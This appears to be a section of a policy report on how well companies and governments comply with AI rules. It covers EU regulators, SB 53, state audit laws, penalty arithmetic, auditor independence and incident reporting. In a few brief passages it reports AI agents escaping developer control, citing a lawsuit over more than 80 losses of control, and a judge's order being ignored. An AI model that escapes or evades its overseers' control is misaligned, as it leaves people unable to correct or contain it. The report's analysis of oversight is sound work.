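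| Case | Clarity | Who decides scope | Who can verify | Cost | Capacity | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | Low | Employer | Anyone, if posted | Medium | Medium | Weak | 18 of 391 employers posted one; true rate unknown |
| US agencies' AI safeguards | Medium | Agency | Agency; auditors later | Medium | Uneven | Weak | Uneven, with many incomplete records |
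| EU states' AI regulators | High | AI Act | Anyone | Low | Disputed | Medium | 11 of 27 finished by November 2026 |
| Commission's high-risk guidelines | High | AI Act | Anyone | Medium | Medium | Weak | Draft over three months late |
| AI training summaries | Medium | Provider, then AI Office | Anyone, in part | Medium | High | Strong | 39 found, about 20 missing |
| SB 53 safety frameworks | Low | Developer, in part | Mostly the developer | Low | High | Strong | One alleged breach, no finding |
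| OpenAI's restructuring agreement | Medium | OpenAI, in part | Attorneys general, in part | Medium | High | Strong | No confirmed breach; much unknown |
| Grok image ban | Medium | Court | xAI; testers by chance | High | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| OpenAI's locked account and saved logs | High | Court | Court and opponents | Low to medium | High | Strong | No known breach |
| Capconvert's restraining order | High | Court | Opponent's expert | Medium | Medium | Strong | Breached |
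| European orders to Clearview | High | Regulator | Clearview | High | Disputed | Weak | No known compliance |
| DeepSeek's warnings in Italy | High | Regulator and company | Anyone | Low | High | Medium | In place, according to the regulator |
| Dutch ruling on SyRI | High | Court | Public, in part | Medium | High | Strong | System abandoned within three months |
| South Wales facial recognition | Medium | Court | Laboratory and regulator | Medium | Medium | Strong | Paused, corrected and resumed |
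| Injunction protecting Anthropic | High | Court | Anthropic and the judge | Low | High | Medium | Obeyed |

Some of these ratings are debatable, and it is easy to rate a duty as burdensome after learning that somebody refused it. Still, a clear duty that anyone can check evidently does not ensure compliance, since most EU governments and the Commission missed deadlines of this kind. When employers or agencies decide the scope of their own duties, it is usually unclear whether they complied.

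Parties complied most reliably when they only had to stop doing something or leave something unchanged. The Dutch government gave up SyRI, OpenAI kept an account locked, and US agencies withdrew their instructions about Anthropic. Parties were late far more often when they had to create something, such as a regulator, a risk assessment or a set of guidelines. This is only a tendency, since Clearview ignored orders to stop, and Benjamin Brown's AI agents kept working after a judge had told him not to use them.

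### Ambiguity, capacity and time

Scholars have argued for decades about why governments keep or break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, hold that deliberate violations are rare. They attribute most failures to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. They compare these causes to defences in court. If the other parties accept the excuse, the government has not, strictly speaking, broken the treaty.

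They start by assuming that states tend to comply, and they admit that nobody can prove it. A compliance rate for treaties would also need a denominator, and it is hard to decide what counts as an occasion for compliance. For example, it is unclear how much weight Iraq's respect for its border with Turkey should get relative to its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

One of their examples of ambiguity closely resembles a dispute about AI. The Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space without breaking a treaty that restricted testing them. A legal unit in the Defense Department conscientiously checked each test against internal rules, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. OpenAI also relied on its own experts and its own reading of its safety framework when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need extra safeguards. Unlike the Defense Department,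 OpenAI published its reading, but it had also written the framework it was interpreting.

Some obligations take more capacity to meet than others. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting air pollution is harder, because a government needs laws, officials and technical knowledge to change what power stations and drivers do. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't comply without technical help.

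The US federal agencies fit this account fairly well, given their staff shortages and unclear responsibilities. Veterans Affairs is an exception, because it completed its records for far more high-impact uses than any other agency.

Clearview does not fit. Its restrictions on searches for Illinois residents suggest it could have done more to obey the European orders. Its argument about jurisdiction might count as ambiguity, but in the Netherlands the company did not file an objection.

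The theory may fail here because Clearview never agreed to the duty. Chayes and Chayes expect states to comply partly because they can bargain over a treaty's terms and refuse to sign one that harms their interests. OpenAI could do the same with its restructuring agreement, and so could DeepSeek with its Italian commitments.

### How much the duty asks for

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that governments usually comply with treaties, but doubt this shows that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestra makes no more mistakes than the other, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestra switched to easier music.

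Governments seldom negotiate treaties that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore consider a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with a shallow treaty is weak evidence that governments would comply with a deeper one without enforcement.

A model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% illustrates why deeper tariff cuts need harsher punishment for cheating. Both countries gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each country would respond to cheating by abandoning the treaty for two periods. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the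 cuts get deeper.

Their reading of the Montreal Protocol is also less flattering. Most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it, which suggests that it required little they weren't already prepared to do. Chayes and Chayes themselves give a starker example from whaling, where governments kept to their agreed quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

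The tariff model doesn't apply directly to a company under a regulator's order, because the company isn't trading concessions with an equal. The idea of depth still applies, and DeepSeek fits it well, since it resisted Italy's data protection authority but accepted a warning that required little of it.

Shallow duties don't reliably produce high compliance among EU governments. Naming a regulator is a small change for them, since they already supervise product safety and data protection through similar bodies, yet many missed the deadline.

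### National patterns in the EU

Some governments may also be habitually late with EU law, whatever the subject. *Complying with Europe* (2005), by Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib, Miriam Hartlapp and Simone Leiber, examined how the 15 countries then in the EU carried out six labour directives, 90 cases in all. It reported major failures and concluded that the Commission had not controlled these failures adequately.

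No single factor predicted the results. Two popular explanations explained very little: how badly an EU rule fits existing national rules, and how many political actors can block a change. The researchers instead grouped countries by how they usually handle EU duties. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2007) later added four newer member states and a fourth group. The last column of the table compares these groups with the record on AI regulators.

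| Group | Usual pattern | Countries | AI regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Complies on time, even when the duty is inconvenient | Denmark, Finland, Sweden | Denmark on time; Finland five months late |
| Domestic politics | Complies unless domestic interests get in the way | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, UK | Germany late; Austria and Belgium had none by November 2026 |
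| Transposition neglect | Does nothing until the Commission intervenes | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal | None of the four was among the six states without an authority in November 2026 |
| Dead letters | Passes laws after political disputes, then applies them poorly | Ireland, Italy, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia | Italy and Slovenia finished in late 2025; Hungary and Slovakia had none by November 2026 |

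Denmark fits its group, and Finland arguably does too, because countries in that group tend to correct their failures quickly. The "neglect" group does not fit, because its four members should have been the slowest to act, but all had at least a provisional authority while Austria and Belgium had none.

The "dead letters" group is hardest to test at this stage, because its main weakness is applying laws after passing them. Years of weak supervision could still follow Italy's early designation. The original research also concerned labour directives from the 1990s, and AI often involves different ministries and interest groups.

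### Late regulators: capacity or will

Lack of capacity is a better excuse for having a weak regulator than for having none. Chayes and Chayes similarly think it fair to hold a state accountable for failing to take the formal legal and administrative steps, but accept that it may struggle to build an effective regulator.

The pattern of delay also makes lack of capacity a doubtful explanation. Austria and Belgium were late despite being rich countries with experienced civil services. All 27 governments listed their fundamental rights bodies, so officials could identify suitable bodies and send the names to Brussels, but the necessary law was often missing.

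Newer EU members do not explain the problem either. Four of the 13 countries that joined in 2004 or later had no authority in November 2026, compared with two of the 14 older members, a difference too small to mean much. *Larger and More Law Abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier, 2016) found that newcomers had complied better with EU law than existing members in three of the EU's four enlargement rounds.

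The European Commission sent governments a letter with practical guidance on what information to submit and how. Such help suits a capacity problem, but it can't secure parliamentary time for a minister.

Low priority probably best explains the delays in appointing regulators. No government is known to have refused to appoint one, but lateness had no immediate consequences, and the proposed Omnibus amendments later gave governments a reason to wait. Capacity will matter more once the authorities have to inspect AI systems. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) already lists limited capacity as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of coordinating many regulators across sectors and borders.

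### What companies did about voluntary promises

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an outside group try to make its model misbehave. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

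Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
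| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The study's abstract gives the last figure as 17%. The difference is exactly what results from giving Palantir a full score in one calculation and zero in the other. Protecting model weights ranks last either way.

Watermarking scored so high partly because half of the companies made no audio or visual models, and so met the commitment without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. This looks like the pattern Downs and colleagues would expect, with the best results where the commitments required the least. But companies also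 have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their models from theft, so secrecy could explain some of the low scores.

The 53% White House figure and the 4.6% of New York employers that posted a bias audit measure different things, so they don't show that voluntary promises work better than law. The White House figure is an average share of indicators among companies that had all chosen to sign, while the New York figure is a share of employers, many of which may have had no duty to post an audit. In the White House scoring, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions conflicted with them.

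The score also doesn't measure what a company would have done without the commitment. Wang and colleagues found that early signatories averaged 69% and the second group 45%. They suspect that the early signatories' existing practices matched the promises better.

### Whether SB 53 asks for more than existing practice

The White House study also gives a rough baseline for SB 53, because it describes the companies a year before the law took effect. By the end of 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already publishing safety evaluations. Those five probably make up much of the small group that SB 53 covers as large developers, so the duty to publish a transparency report with each new model likely adds little to what they were already doing.

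The duty to publish a safety framework is probably shallow too, since a developer can satisfy it with a document that is less detailed than its voluntary policy.

The confidential duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state, probably require companies to change more than the public ones do. Few companies had shown any comparable sharing with government in 2024. SB 53 therefore seems to require less new behaviour where the public can check compliance than where it can't. If every covered company publishes a framework, that will be weak evidence that the law changed what companies do.

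A shallow law can still be useful if it stops companies from weakening their safety practices. Suppose competition would have led a developer to stop publishing its safety tests in 2027. A law that preserves 2025 practices would then require more each year relative to what the developer would otherwise have done, even though its text stayed the same. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without SB 53, so its depth can only be estimated.

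### Deadlines that move

A gap can also close because lawmakers reduce the duty. Suppose a company had to complete ten tasks by 2 August 2026 to meet the EU's rules on hiring software, and had completed four by late July. It was heading for a gap of six tasks. When the Omnibus moved the deadline to December 2027, the gap on 2 August became zero, although the company had done no more work and job applicants were no better protected.

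The US government made a similar change when the Trump administration replaced the Biden-era memorandum. The replacement gave an agency that had missed the original deadline for its AI safeguards another 16 months. Reclassifying a single system has the same effect on a smaller scale. When immigration officials moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", its missing safeguards no longer counted as a failure to meet the full requirements.

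Governments sometimes change a duty to strengthen it rather than to hide failure. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty often has to start with modest demands and tighten them as governments gain experience. The ozone agreements developed this way. A 1985 convention required little more than cooperation on research, a 1987 protocol called for halving the use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and a 1990 amendment aimed to end their use by 2000.

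The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties in the AI rules but added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Anyone tracking compliance should therefore record a rule's original deadline as well as its current one, because otherwise a government that delays a rule will look as successful as one that carries it out.

### How far the cases can support a prediction

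The cross-case table has 15 rows, while six features with three possible ratings each would give 729 combinations, so a reader can find a row to support almost any theory. The rows also aren't independent, since OpenAI appears in several of them. OpenAI is unusually prominent and discloses a lot, which gives critics and prosecutors more material.

The cases over-represent visible disputes and include only duties that made it into the final rules. The duties that companies would have found hardest to meet often never become law, so nobody can observe how companies would have treated them. For example, California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53.

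The possible predictors also occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The court orders that parties obeyed tended to have clear wording, an opponent who was watching and a judge with power over the party, and any of these could explain why. In New York, employers decide whether the law covers them and the city has weak powers to investigate, so we can't tell from the low number of posted audits which problem matters more.

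Comparing what a single party did and did not deliver is more informative than comparing different parties, because much else stays the same. Some EU governments listed their fundamental rights bodies but appointed no AI regulator. Similarly, providers completed much of the AI Office's form for training summaries but left out the required list of websites, so a general lack of capacity is a poor explanation. The legal risk of naming those websites is a more likely one.

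## Which enforcement mechanisms close the gap

A provider that omits the list of websites from its training summary may have calculated that a copyright lawsuit would cost more than a fine. The economist Gary Becker described this kind of calculation in 1968, treating offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the likelihood and size of the punishment.

### When compliance pays

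For a company that cares only about money, compliance pays when

p × F > g

where p is the probability of having to pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and g is the gain from breaking the rule. Dividing both sides by F gives the break-even probability, g / F. If the real probability is lower than that, the company does better by breaking the rule.

Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. With a $600 million penalty, the developer would break even on average if the probability of punishment were 50 / 600, or 8.3%. With a $1 million penalty, the developer would be $49 million better off even if punishment were certain.

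A developer that breaches an obligation is usually less likely to pay a penalty than to get caught. Somebody has to discover the breach, and an authority then has to bring a case, win it and collect the money. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, the developer pays only about 6% of the time, and even the $600 million penalty is too small. For Clearview in Europe, the chance of collecting the money is close to zero, so doubling its fines would achieve little.

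Real companies also worry about their reputation, and many obey laws they could profitably break. The formula is most useful for showing when a penalty can't be why a company complies.

### What the penalties amount to

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $38,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 violations at $2,500 for each of two defendants | $400,000 | 11 minutes |
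| Maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| EU fine of 3% of annual turnover | $600 million | 11 days |

The SB 53 penalty can still deter small breaches. If a developer would save $200,000 by not writing a proper transparency report, the expected penalty exceeds the savings once the chance of being penalized is above 20%, and outsiders can easily notice a missing report. The penalty is far too small to stop a profitable release unless a court finds dozens of violations.

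The $400,000 is an illustrative figure based on California's lawsuit against OpenAI, calculated by counting each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant. A court could count fewer violations, since not all 80 were attacks on outside parties.

The penalty could also be much higher, because the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial court counted about 275,000 deceptive communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. The company still owed $302 million after an appeal. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty, at $2,500 per violation, would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The way judges count violations could therefore affect the total far more than the $2,500 limit does.

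PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida, in a separate suit, is seeking a higher penalty of up to $10,000 per violation and has named Altman, the chief executive, as a defendant. A penalty he had to pay himself could affect his decisions more than the same penalty paid by the company.

The Amsterdam order against xAI has a different weakness, which is that its penalty of €100,000 a day is capped at €10 million and reaches that cap after 100 days. If xAI disobeyed for a year and Offlimits could prove it for every day, the last 265 days would add no penalty, and the average would be about €27,400 a day. A cap protects a company from ruin over an honest dispute about compliance, but it also limits the penalty for refusing to comply.

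### What each mechanism needs

| Mechanism | What it needs | What followed when someone used it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | Proof of a past breach; property the authority can seize | Clearview is not known to have paid any of its EU fines |
| Periodic penalty | Proof that the breach continues; a high enough cap | No known effect on Clearview; no known claim over Grok |
| Disgorgement (giving up profits) | A way to trace profits to the breach | California wants it from OpenAI; no ruling yet |
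| Market restriction | Control over access to a market the company values | OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023; DeepSeek disputed the regulator's authority in 2025 |
| Release approval | An approver with enough information, staff and independence | OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays, according to its chair |
| Mandatory audit | A clear standard, access and an independent auditor | 18 of 391 New York employers posted one; true rate unknown |
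| Incident reports | A definition that covers near misses | The Hugging Face attack reportedly fell outside SB 53's rules |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee who knows of the breach and can afford to report it | No publicly known case under SB 53 |
| Private lawsuit | Someone who knows of the harm and can pay for a case | Offlimits won an order 30 days after serving its summonses |

Market restriction has the clearest success outside the cases above. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, more information about its use of data, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The Garante could put pressure on OpenAI without collecting a fine because the company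 was losing Italian users every day.

The Garante won no such concession when it blocked DeepSeek two years later. A restriction works best when the company wants access to the market and can afford the changes. Because it also deprives users of a product they may value, it is a harsh response to a missing document.

Disgorgement alone doesn't deter a breach, even though the sum grows with the gain, because a company that only has to return its profit when it is caught still gains on average. To deter it, a court would have to add a penalty larger than g × (1 − p) / p, where g is the gain and p is the chance that the company has to pay. For a gain of $50 million and a 25% chance of paying, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million, on top of the returned profits. In OpenAI's case, the state would also have to show which profits came from unsafe testing, which would be difficult because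 a test earns nothing directly.

Penalties are limited by what a company can pay. If a model caused $2 trillion of damage, its developer would probably go bankrupt long before compensating the victims, and the threat of a larger penalty would make no difference. This is a good reason to use mechanisms that can catch a problem before the harm occurs, such as release approval and audits.

### The state audit laws

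In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It was the first to require an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in the other two states.

| Law | Start | Must developers have an audit? | Who pays the auditor | What becomes public |
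|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year, if they are large | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | No | The company under assessment | The criteria, but not necessarily any audit |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | No | Whoever buys the audit | Information about the auditors |
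| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | No audit duty | The developer's own documents |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows SB 53 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Under the Act, an auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

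The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it normally has to explain what kind of material it removed. The act also gives the attorney general access only to a redacted version, so the state may need a separate investigation to learn what was removed.

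The audit tests whether a developer follows its framework, which the developer writes itself, as in California. It doesn't test whether the framework is good. The required audit also doesn't cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in another section of the act. The auditor would still look at the developer's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework must describe them.

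A large developer that fails to have an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. These are small sums, but a missing audit is easy to notice. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the state's costs of administering the act. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which researchers can use to see which companies to check for audits. SB 53 doesn't provide such a list, though this one will leave out any company that illegally fails to file.

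California's governor signed two AI audit bills on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to hire an auditor. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". They must report to the state every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the state's standards will be relevant evidence but won't settle the case.

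That gives companies some reason to buy an audit, but also a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced audit standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version has no such commission.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. Earlier drafts banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, though it also has a general rule against conflicts of interest.

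The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, its representative Laura Bennett argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a register without them would create distrust. The same problem could arise sooner in Illinois, where the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but no settled equivalent exists for checking whether a developer has controlled the risk of a catastrophe.

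New York removed an audit requirement from its RAISE Act during negotiations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final act also lacks the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). But the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore clarify duties without a new statute.

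### Whether auditors can be independent of their clients

Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the result of an audit. Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was higher.

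For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid the auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as legal, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

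Bond ratings provide evidence that assessors may favor the companies that pay them, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's ratings were higher on average, and that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies. Rules against result-based fees are therefore unlikely to be enough to keep assessors impartial.

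The pressure on AI auditors could be stronger still, because they will have few customers. If the Illinois law covers the five to eight large developers that Brookings estimated for SB 53, an auditor who upsets one of them loses between an eighth and a fifth of its possible customers. Illinois could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from the fees it already collects from developers. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy, since there is no single number to measure, but a second auditor could rerun a sample of safety tests or check whether a monitoring system had been on.

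### Whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that an annual audit would miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, employees revealed 17%, auditors 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

The Illinois act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update. Directors and officers who are not accused in the reports must see them every quarter.

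Anonymity may not protect someone on a small team, because managers can guess who knew about a problem. The definition also leaves out many people who might notice a breach, such as an engineer who maintains test servers but has no safety role. They would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Financial rewards for whistleblowers may matter as much as protection. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of fraud cases in the healthcare industry, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Illinois offers no such reward, and any penalties go into a fund for the attorney general's office. A safety researcher who reports an employer could lose a very large salary and receive no reward.

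### Whether heavy penalties discourage disclosure

A company that expects punishment for an incident has a reason to hide it. Suppose an incident reveals that a developer breached its framework, and the state always demands $1 million for such a breach. If the developer reports the incident, it pays $1 million. If it hides the incident, it has a 20% chance of being found out and paying $2 million, half for the breach and half for the failure to report. Hiding the incident therefore costs $400,000 on average, $600,000 less than reporting it.

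Reporting would make financial sense only if the developer expected at least a 50% chance of discovery. Raising both penalties tenfold would leave that threshold unchanged. But if the penalty for hiding the incident were $9 million and the penalty for the breach stayed at $1 million, the threshold would fall to 10%. The objection therefore holds against heavy penalties for what a report reveals, but not against heavy penalties for concealment.

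Aviation regulators have long offered some protection to people who report mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

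In 2001, Denmark went further and made reporting compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers. It protected those who reported from punishment in most cases and made failure to report an offence. Denmark's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase gave the company far more near misses to learn from, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

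Data breaches show that companies may conceal failures from regulators. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers while federal officials were investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not disclose the breach for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the federal investigation. German law tries to prevent such concealment by generally requiring a company's consent before regulators can use its own breach report to fine it.

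The Illinois act makes incident reports confidential but offers no leniency to developers that submit them. The reports go directly to the attorney general, who can sue over what they reveal. American pilots distrusted a similar arrangement in 1975.

California's lawsuit could also make developers more cautious about documenting incidents. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control, and the state then used that number against it. Other companies may record fewer incidents or describe them more vaguely. However, Rijo reports in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (2026) that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, so the public was not getting a full account before the lawsuit either.

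A state can't copy the aviation schemes unchanged, because pilots rarely profit from the mistakes they report, whereas a developer may save millions by neglecting its monitoring. If reporting gave full immunity, a company could file a report after each escape and keep those savings. A state could instead waive penalties for near misses that a developer reports within 72 hours, but keep the power to order repairs and to punish a developer that knew about a fault and kept testing.
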